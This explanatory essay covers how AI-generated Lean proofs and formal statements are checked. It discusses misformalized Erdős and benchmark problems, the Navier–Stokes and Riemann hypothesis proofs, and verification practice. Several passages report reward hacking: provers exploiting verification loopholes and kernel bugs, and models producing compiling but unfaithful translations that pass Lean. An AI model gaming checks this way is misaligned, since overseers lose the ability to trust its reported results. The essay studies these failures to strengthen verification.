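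Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend basing the training reward on the strictest available check, because provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". This prediction is too strong, since DeepSeek's models left only one gap in 439 published miniF2F solutions. Planning for loopholes is still sensible, because a developer who finds one late may have to discard much of the training. However, strict checking can take a lot of memory. One valid miniF2F proof from DeepSeek needed about 18 gigabytes, and some users' computers could not finish checking it. Developers could reduce the computation by running a fast check first, running the strict check on every attempt that passes, and rewarding only proofs that pass both.

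Developers can also have models look for loopholes before training starts. GPT-5.6 models helped find both the July 22 kernel bug and the string fault that Trail of Bits reported. A model that can find such faults in a security review could also find them during training, so the review should use a model at least as capable as the prover.

Many published proofs have not gone through these checks. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, but in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that the post recommends for AI-generated code.

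By December, the online service Comparator Live was reporting results from six kernel checks. If the kernels do not share code, agreement among them makes a soundness bug much less likely to go unnoticed. It does not protect against a wrong statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that passed all six checks.

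## Formal statements that differ from the intended problem

Mathematicians and models make mistakes when they translate a problem into Lean, and sometimes the original wording differs from what its author meant. A prover may then solve an easier problem than the intended one, with a proof that passes every check.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed a very large number of problems, and Thomas Bloom collects them on the website erdosproblems.com. Problem 124 concerns sums of powers. Choose different whole numbers d₁, …, d_r, all at least 3, such that

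$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/(3−1) + 1/(4−1) + 1/(7−1) = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power used at most once. Its difficulty depends on whether the sum may include 1, the zeroth power of every base.

*Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) posed the harder version, in which the sums may use only the powers of each base d from dᵏ upward, for a fixed k ≥ 1. The bases must have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. In 1997, two collections of Erdős's problems included a version that allows the zeroth power.

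The 1997 version has a short proof. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each base. Take any number M in the list and let S be the sum of the numbers before it. If dᵐ is the first power of d that is at least M, the smaller powers of d add up to

$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{M-1}{d-1}.$$

Summing this over all the bases gives S ≥ M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So if the numbers before M can produce every total from 0 to S, including M extends the range to S + M without a gap. The list starts with 1, so the range grows until it covers every whole number.

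In the harder version, the same calculation shows only that S ≥ M − C, where C depends on the bases and k. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, C is 4. This leaves room for gaps (1, 2, 5 and 6 are not sums of the allowed powers), and the argument does not prove that the gaps eventually stop.

In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev describes how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved the easy version of Erdős problem 124 in late November 2025. He gave Aristotle several open problems on a Friday night, and by the next morning it had proved this one in Lean without human help. The Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public repository of formalized problems that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025.

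The news reached the Lean community's forum on November 30, in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm the statement first. Bloom replied a few hours later that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but appeared to have no bearing on the harder question from 1996. He speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997. The repository's current file, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, states the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easy one.

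Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this case a misformalization, but the main mismatch, between the 1996 problem and its 1997 wording, predates the Lean file. A reviewer who compared the Lean statement with the 1997 wording would have missed it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the repository, reports that the file also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

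Aristotle also exposed plain translation errors. The formal statement of problem 480 had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the error. Problem 56 has a genuine counterexample from 1994, in which one parameter equals 212. While Alexeev was formalizing it, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters like 2, because the stated conjecture lacked a hypothesis that the original had left more or less implicit.

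### How a statement changes its meaning

Contributors to the Google DeepMind repository have fixed 291 misformalizations. *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause, and the table gives an example of each.

| Cause | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The translator misstated the content | 140 | A hypothesis in the source is missing from the Lean version. |
| The translator misunderstood a Lean type or operation | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree. |
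| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | A question about large N becomes a claim about every N. |
| The literature misreported the problem | 15 | "At most" disappears from a condition on the size of a set of colors. |
| The translator misread Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced parenthesis changes what a limit applies to. |
| The source contains a mathematical error | 1 | Problem 728 lacks an upper bound and is trivial as written. |

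About 87% of the errors arose in translation and the rest in the sources. If a translator omits a hypothesis, for example, the theorem becomes stronger than intended and may be false. One competition problem is to prove that the midpoints between pairs of 997 points include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false.

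A missing hypothesis can also be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the textbook's assumption of finite dimension. They write that the result needs this assumption, but it also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard logic includes. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's.

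Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction. A problem in the FormalMath benchmark concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d with d dividing n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides a_n. The Lean version also assumes this condition for n = 0. In mathlib, the list of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, so a prover can finish without any number theory. CombiBench once had a similar fault. One hypothesis was that an infinite word had no period smaller than N, but it counted 0 as a period, and every word repeats after zero steps. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem.

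A formal statement can also make a problem easier by dropping part of the conclusion, which is less obvious. A 1983 IMO problem requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and the cases of equality, but several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality. A 1981 problem requires the value of f(4, 1981), where f is defined recursively. One translation requires only a formula relating f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y), so the prover never has to state the value. Both Lean theorems are true, so a program that looks for contradictions would not flag them.

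Lean's conventions for arithmetic cause many of the remaining errors. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative real number both give 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division of natural numbers drops the remainder.

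One problem is to find when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 for t between 1 and 6, and the answer is t = 2. If t is a natural number, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0 and the expression as 180, so t = 2 doesn't satisfy the equation. Another is to find the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. Natural-number division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, which makes 9 the smallest solution. No prover can prove either statement as written, although both look correct to a reader who doesn't know how Lean handles natural-number arithmetic.

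### Defects in the standard benchmarks

The audit that Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 covered evaluation loopholes such as the `apply?` fault, but most of it concerns faulty statements. The researchers wrote programs that search Lean statements for common errors. For instance, if a statement contains a division, one program tries to prove that the divisor is never zero and issues a warning if it cannot. Others look for counterexamples or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. The researchers ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all, and obtained 4,833 findings.

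That total is not an error rate, because most findings are only warnings, and 13 of the 55 that the researchers labeled by hand were false alarms. It also counts many problems more than once, since seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F and two of those contain the same statements. Only 398 findings come with a mechanical certificate. Of these, 199 are the axioms in ProverBench, which do not show that a statement is mistranslated. Another 79 are counterexamples, which prove that the statement is false.

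Defects in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. After the researchers corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solved three of them and the 8-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover solved two. Neither had solved any before. Statements that are too weak raise scores. The provers the researchers tested did worse on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements than on the original, though the paper gives no figures for this. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark with many bad statements may still produce a plausible score.

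The checking programs cannot find errors that leave a statement true and well formed, so the researchers asked language models to look for those. They chose 92 problems, many with errors that users had reported or that later versions had corrected. For each problem, the model answered six questions, one for each kind of error. The models found 80% to 91% of the real errors, but only 20% to 30% of the errors they reported were real. The published figures imply that about 15% of the 552 questions concerned a real error, so if a model had reported errors at random, about 15% of them would have been real.

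Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the model misclassified. Newer models would probably do better than those in the test, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were weakest on what the audit calls formalization errors, such as contradictory premises or a mistranslated goal. The researchers recommend using the models to choose which statements a person should read. An automatic filter with this precision would discard several good statements for every bad one.

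### Why compiler feedback widens the gap

A translator can see immediately whether a statement compiles, meaning that Lean can process it without errors, but Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the intended one. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from four university textbooks. Each system had to write the statements in Lean but not prove them. The researchers accepted an output if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

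Their own system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could request a draft from a specialized translator, look up definitions and run Lean on its attempts. Of its 227 outputs, 198 compiled, and the judges accepted 131 of those. Three human reviewers graded all 67 compiling outputs that the judges had rejected, and a majority considered 13 faithful. An expert who examined 70 of the accepted outputs found three unfaithful. If that share holds for all 131 accepted outputs, about 138 of the 198 compiling statements were faithful and about three in ten were not.

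The table shows how the result changed with the tools available to the agent.

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Lean feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Feedback, search and drafts | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Lean feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but it also raised the number that compiled with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76. An error message identifies code that Lean cannot interpret, and the agent can remove the error either by expressing the condition correctly or by replacing it with something simpler. The translator in LeanSide, also under pressure to produce code that compiles, repaired students' mistakes.

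In the textbook version of one example, an analytic function has a logarithm on a domain exactly when it is never zero and sends every loop in the domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second condition ignores the loop in the domain and requires only that some shrinkable loop exist at the image point, so a constant loop always satisfies it. The Lean theorem therefore implies that every analytic function that is never zero has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero.

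Some of the wider gap probably comes from the statements themselves. Without feedback, the agent could compile only 54 statements, presumably the easier ones, so the additional statements that compiled with feedback would have been harder to translate faithfully by any method. Long repairs are still a warning sign. When the agent had feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the outputs that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Looking up definitions helped the agent avoid bad repairs. Adding search to feedback reduced the number of compiling statements by 14 but slightly increased the number the judges accepted.

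### Why AlphaProof could learn from bad translations

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. It learned from imperfect translations. A language model translated problems written in ordinary language into millions of Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained by reinforcement learning to prove or disprove them (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025).

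The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof was learning to prove Lean statements, not to answer the original problems. If the translator changed "m * n is even" to "2 * m * n is even", AlphaProof received a different exercise, but Lean still graded its proof correctly. A false statement could be useful too, since the system could earn a reward by disproving it. But statements with contradictory hypotheses are trivial to prove, and a prover that sees many of them may learn to look for contradictions before trying the mathematics. Mistranslations are a bigger problem for JURY-RL, because it rewards answers to the original problems.

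If 20% of a million translations are unfaithful to the original problems, a prover can still train on all million, because its proofs are graded correctly against the formal statements. But a mathematician who announces a proof of a particular conjecture relies on one translation, and if that translation is unfaithful, the announcement is wrong. For the 2024 IMO, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

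Careful human work reduces errors but does not eliminate them. A person reviews every contribution to the Google DeepMind repository, yet an audit of 100 of its solved and supporting statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the intended problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

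Three weakened statements in a hundred can account for most of a prover's apparent discoveries, because it is much more likely to solve those than the genuine open problems. If it solves half of the weakened statements and 1% of the other 97, it will solve about 1.5 weakened problems for every genuine one, so about 60% of its apparent discoveries will be solutions to the wrong problem. This is consistent with what the repository's maintainers find. They regularly run AlphaProof and similar provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations.

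Resolving even a faithful formal statement may settle less than a headline suggests. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with a general language model, resolved nine statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously solved only four of them. The answer to one part of problem 741 depends on the definition of "density". The system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. For problem 138, the system solved only a variant that Erdős had also posed.

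### Testing whether a statement is faithful

A person or a model has to compare the formal statement with the intended problem, but mechanical tests can make the comparison easier. The Google DeepMind repository contains 2,144 small test statements, many of which check that a definition behaves as expected in simple cases. If a prover disproves a case that mathematicians have already proved, the definition is probably wrong. Trying to prove and disprove the main statement also helps, as problems 480 and 56 showed, but it is less likely to expose a mistranslation that leaves the problem hard.

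Another safeguard is to fix the statement before anyone has a proof. For their benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 Lean statements from the repository and had a model translate the other 18, which Bloom checked against the original problems. Where a problem had several readings, Bloom chose the one closest to the problem's intent. Comparator checks submissions against these fixed statements, so a model cannot substitute a more convenient version. OpenAI used the same safeguard in 2026 when it proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof uses the repository's existing statement of the problem with only technical changes. In both cases, the result still depends on whether the person who approved the statement understood it correctly.

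Experts often disagree about whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Three reviewers graded Aristotle's translations of a sample of the textbook statements, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of the outputs. The rule that combines the two model judges matched the majority of the reviewers on 54 of 59 outputs, so by this measure it was about as reliable as a single reviewer.

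Zhang and colleagues give an example of an error that a reader can easily miss. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This assumes that every matrix in the set is invertible, but the Lean version omits that assumption. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini nevertheless gave the Lean version 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

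As translators improve, the judge can become less reliable than the translator. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produced 227 formal statements without tools. Of these, 94.3% and 96.0% compiled, respectively, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83.3% of each model's 227 statements. Two newer models, one with access to Lean, then reviewed the 54 statements that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. They attributed only four of the rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2 or defects in the textbook statements. The review was not fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 assessed its own translations. It also covered only rejected statements, so the number of errors among the accepted ones is unknown.

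As a translator improves, the share of a judge's rejections that are justified is likely to fall. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a translator's statements are unfaithful, about 79% of the judge's rejections are justified. If only 1% are unfaithful, the share drops to about 8%, although the judge is as accurate as before. A developer who used this judge's rejection rate to estimate a strong translator's error rate would greatly overestimate it.

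Lean can do part of the work when a trusted formal statement already exists. Zhang and colleagues started with 40 translations that their expert had confirmed. A program then searched for Lean proofs that each confirmed statement and another accepted translation of the same sentence implied each other. It succeeded for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 in which the two statements were written differently. The program also had to check that each proof used the other statement, because any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other. The remaining 70 pairs may be equivalent too. GPT-5.2 had also graded inconsistently, giving different grades to the two translations in nine pairs by the newer models that Lean proved equivalent. But two equivalent statements can both be wrong, and only the expert's reading connected the 40 starting statements to the textbooks.

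## Proved theorems without a checked written proof

A valid Lean proof of a faithfully formalized theorem shows that the theorem is true, but a written proof of the same theorem may use a different argument and could still be wrong. Two of the most famous results of 2026 raised this problem. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and some estimates in the paper do not match the Lean code. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with no paper.

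### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official version lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Under A and B, a flow with no outside force never breaks down, while under C and D, a flow can break down even though its starting motion and the force on it are smooth.

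OpenAI announced a proof of C and D on September 8 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and the fluid's speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the argument about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI also released a paper of more than 120 pages, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*.

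Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. That confidence is justified for the theorem, since the Lean proof uses a problem statement that already existed in Google DeepMind's repository, but it does not automatically extend to the paper's written proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of that proof with the Lean code and finds that the arguments differ.

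Autoformalization can refer to two tasks. In the easier one, a model starts with a faithful formal statement and a written proof, and it succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of the statement. The model can therefore use the written proof as a guide, abandon it wherever Lean reports an error, and still succeed. In the harder task, every definition, lemma and step has to keep its meaning, so only this task tests the written proof.

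### A false proof of a true inequality

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra the following "proof". The roots of p are −1, which counts twice, and 1, which counts once. Therefore

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2,$$

and this is at least 0 because both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1.

The factorization is wrong. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The last step is wrong too, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization comes from grouping the terms:

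$$x^3-x^2-x+1=x^2(x-1)-(x-1)=(x^2-1)(x-1)=(x+1)(x-1)^2.$$

Now 1 is a double root. The factor (x − 1)² is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

The researchers asked the model to write the false argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof with the correct roots. A Lean proof of the corrected argument can look like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
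    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
```

If the line that begins with `have` had contained the false factorization, `ring` would have failed and Lean would have reported an error there, so a faithful translation would have exposed the mistake. But the request was for a translation that was faithful and also compiled, and a faithful translation of a false argument does not compile. The model produced one that compiled, which Lean can check, but was not faithful, which Lean cannot check.

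A correct argument can also change in translation. A second example is the theorem that the trace of A² is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof first diagonalizes A, while the model's Lean proof writes the trace as the sum of the squares of A's entries. Both proofs are valid, and the Lean proof is simpler, but Lean has not checked the diagonalization in the written proof.

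Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how anyone with a subscription to a frontier model can now verify their papers in Lean. A mathematician who did this with the cubic would learn that the inequality holds, but might not learn that the written proof was wrong.

### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper is in equation (8.19). It concerns functions F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Let N be the operation of differentiating in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). If F has average value zero, there is exactly one function with average zero whose derivative in that direction is F, and N⁻¹F denotes this function. The lemma bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F using those of F. If ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value reached by G or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are

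$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le C_m\|F\|_{m+4},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_m\le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs four extra derivatives of F and the Lean proof needs five, so the Lean estimate is weaker.

The difference comes from the way the two proofs add up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k = (k₁, k₂) made of two whole numbers. Three things determine how much a wave can contribute to the mth derivatives of N⁻¹F:

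- Control of m + 4 derivatives of F keeps the wave's size below a multiple of |k|^−(m+4).
- Undoing N divides it by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, which can be as small as about 1/|k|, so its size may grow by a factor of |k|.
- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a multiple of |k|^m.

The total is a multiple of |k|⁻³. The sum of |k|⁻³ over all pairs of whole numbers except (0, 0) is finite, because in two dimensions such a sum converges for any exponent below −2. The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent −4, which requires one more derivative.

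The paper's bound is correct, although the Lean code does not prove it, and a reader can check the only delicate part by hand. The product of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ and (−√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂ is k₂² − 2k₁k₂ − k₁². This is an integer, and because √2 is irrational, it is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero. For every other frequency, its absolute value is at least 1. The second factor is at most a constant multiple of |k| in absolute value, so the first is at least a constant multiple of 1/|k|.

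### A different route to the pressure bound

The second mismatch is more substantial. Equation (10.19) belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same fluid problem have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The proof multiplies by a function χ_R that equals 1 inside a ball of radius R and falls smoothly to 0 outside it, then estimates what happens near the edge of the ball. The quantity to control is I, the integral of π w · ∇χ_R over all of space. The paper's bound is

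$$|I|\le C\left(\frac{S^{3/2}+S^{1/2}}{R}+\frac{S^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

while the closest theorem in the Lean code has

$$|I|\le C\left(\frac{(1+S^{1/2})(RD+1)}{R^2}+\frac{S^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right).$$

Here S measures the size of w in and around the ball, and D measures how rapidly w varies there. The constant C does not depend on R. The last terms agree, but the first terms differ, and only the Lean version contains D. Another inequality in the paper bounds S in terms of D, but removing D from the Lean bound would require bounding D in terms of S. One estimate therefore cannot simply replace the other, although both go to zero as R grows if S and D stay bounded.

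Both proofs express the pressure difference through operators called Riesz transforms, but they bound the resulting pressure term differently. The paper cites a published theorem about these operators. The Lean proof splits the integral at a different point and moves the operators onto the other factor, where a more elementary property is enough. This requires a derivative of w, which is where D comes from. GPT-6 Astra may have taken this route because the cited theorem would have been harder to formalize. The Lean estimate is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time in the interval, while the paper's holds at almost every time.

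### How much the mismatches matter

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but state that they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

Two estimates from a long paper cannot show how common mismatches are, because the researchers looked for differences instead of sampling at random. They used GPT-6 Astra to help, and it described each difference in about three minutes. They told the model in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, which could have encouraged false alarms, but the printed formulas and the Lean code confirm what it reported. They expect more mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, although they have examined it only briefly.

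A Lean proof of the theorem rules out the possibility that the paper argues for a false conclusion, so their further claim that the correctness of a formal proof has no bearing on the correctness of the written one is too strong. If the Lean code also proves one of the paper's lemmas in the same or a stronger form, that lemma is true as well, whatever the quality of its written proof. This doesn't apply to estimate (8.19), because the Lean version is weaker.

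A developer could close much of the gap by writing each of the paper's lemmas in Lean exactly as printed, and only then proving it. A translator that can still revise the statements during the proof may repair their errors, as LeanSide's did. If the statements can no longer change, a false lemma cannot be proved. Lean would still not have checked the paper's own argument for each lemma, but a referee would have only those short arguments left to read.

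Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the finished Lean proof back into English is not a shortcut. Someone would have to check that the new text matches the Lean proof and then that it matches the paper.

### Why no program can resolve every ambiguity

A translator sometimes has to work out whether a passage makes sense before translating it. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always work this out. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k with whole-number coefficients. The author defines M as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(M + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

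The remark holds for every number r, but M may not exist. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. M then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and `ring` proves the identity.

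A translator that never makes this mistake has to determine whether M exists. By the theorem, no program can determine this for every polynomial when there are nine or more variables x₁, …, x_k, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in all cases.

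The proof uses a known result that every computer program has a corresponding polynomial equation, which has a solution for n exactly when the program stops on input n. So M exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Someone with the imaginary device could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find such an input if there were one. But if the program stops on every input, the search never ends. The theorem rules out any better method. The researchers obtain harder and harder versions, without limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of M.

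This worst-case result rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right, but not one that translates nearly all real papers correctly and declines the rest. Bastounis and colleagues promise later work on trustworthy translators. Despite the halting problem, programmers can prove that particular programs stop, and Lean requires such proofs for many recursive definitions. Similarly, mathematicians normally show that a number exists before defining it as the smallest of its kind, so a translator only has to check that argument, and can report a gap if the argument is missing. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, including one that people carry out by hand.

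The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper, where the two estimates are clear. A more likely cause is that GPT-6 Astra needed only a proof that Lean would accept.

Failures in practice are better evidence that faithful translation is hard. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a formalized statement in that book without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other models.

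### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is about the zeta function. For real numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

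Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after working on it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments. The files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code also proves the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

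A four-page note sketches how the ideas developed from Stepanov's method, which uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating this method over the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude drafted a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Alpöge also admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

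### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, in the Xena post on OpenAI's October papers, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code: does the formal statement match the intended theorem, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities answered them the day after the release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

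Mathlib already had a statement of the hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project behind it, which also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions from the same definitions. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\ne 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

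The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined but mathlib assigns it a value. According to the communities, experts in both Lean and number theory have vetted the statement.

It is often hard to tell whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Buzzard shows how a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem can be false because it allows zero, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions, and he considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the classification false, but not against errors that would make it easier to prove. For about 38 of the 290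 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

Compiling is a simple test, but a large proof needs a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis and obtained the same export file, which records the complete proof in a form that other programs can check.

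To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a short file that states the theorem and imports only mathlib. Two separately written programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that all 8,322 mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

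The fourth question was the most pressing after the Collatz affair, especially because some of Alpöge's code bypasses the front-end checks, as the Collatz "disproof" did. The official kernel accepted every compiled file. Nanoda accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Con-leche and its Rust translation, con-ron, are new kernels with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that compiler bugs remain possible and that the proof assumes set theory is consistent.

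A few checks ran into problems that are not evidence against the proof. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's definitions. Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit and passed when the limit was raised. The communities' statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that this run was still going the next morning. The delay hardly matters, because the same kernel had already accepted the compiled files and other kernels had accepted the export.

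Claude helped produce the proof, Sutherland used it to run the checks, and it wrote con-leche under a Lean developer's supervision. This much involvement would be a serious concern if a model were judging the proof, but the verdicts come from ordinary programs that anyone can rerun, and one of them, nanoda, is older than the proof.

### A human proof that nobody has certified

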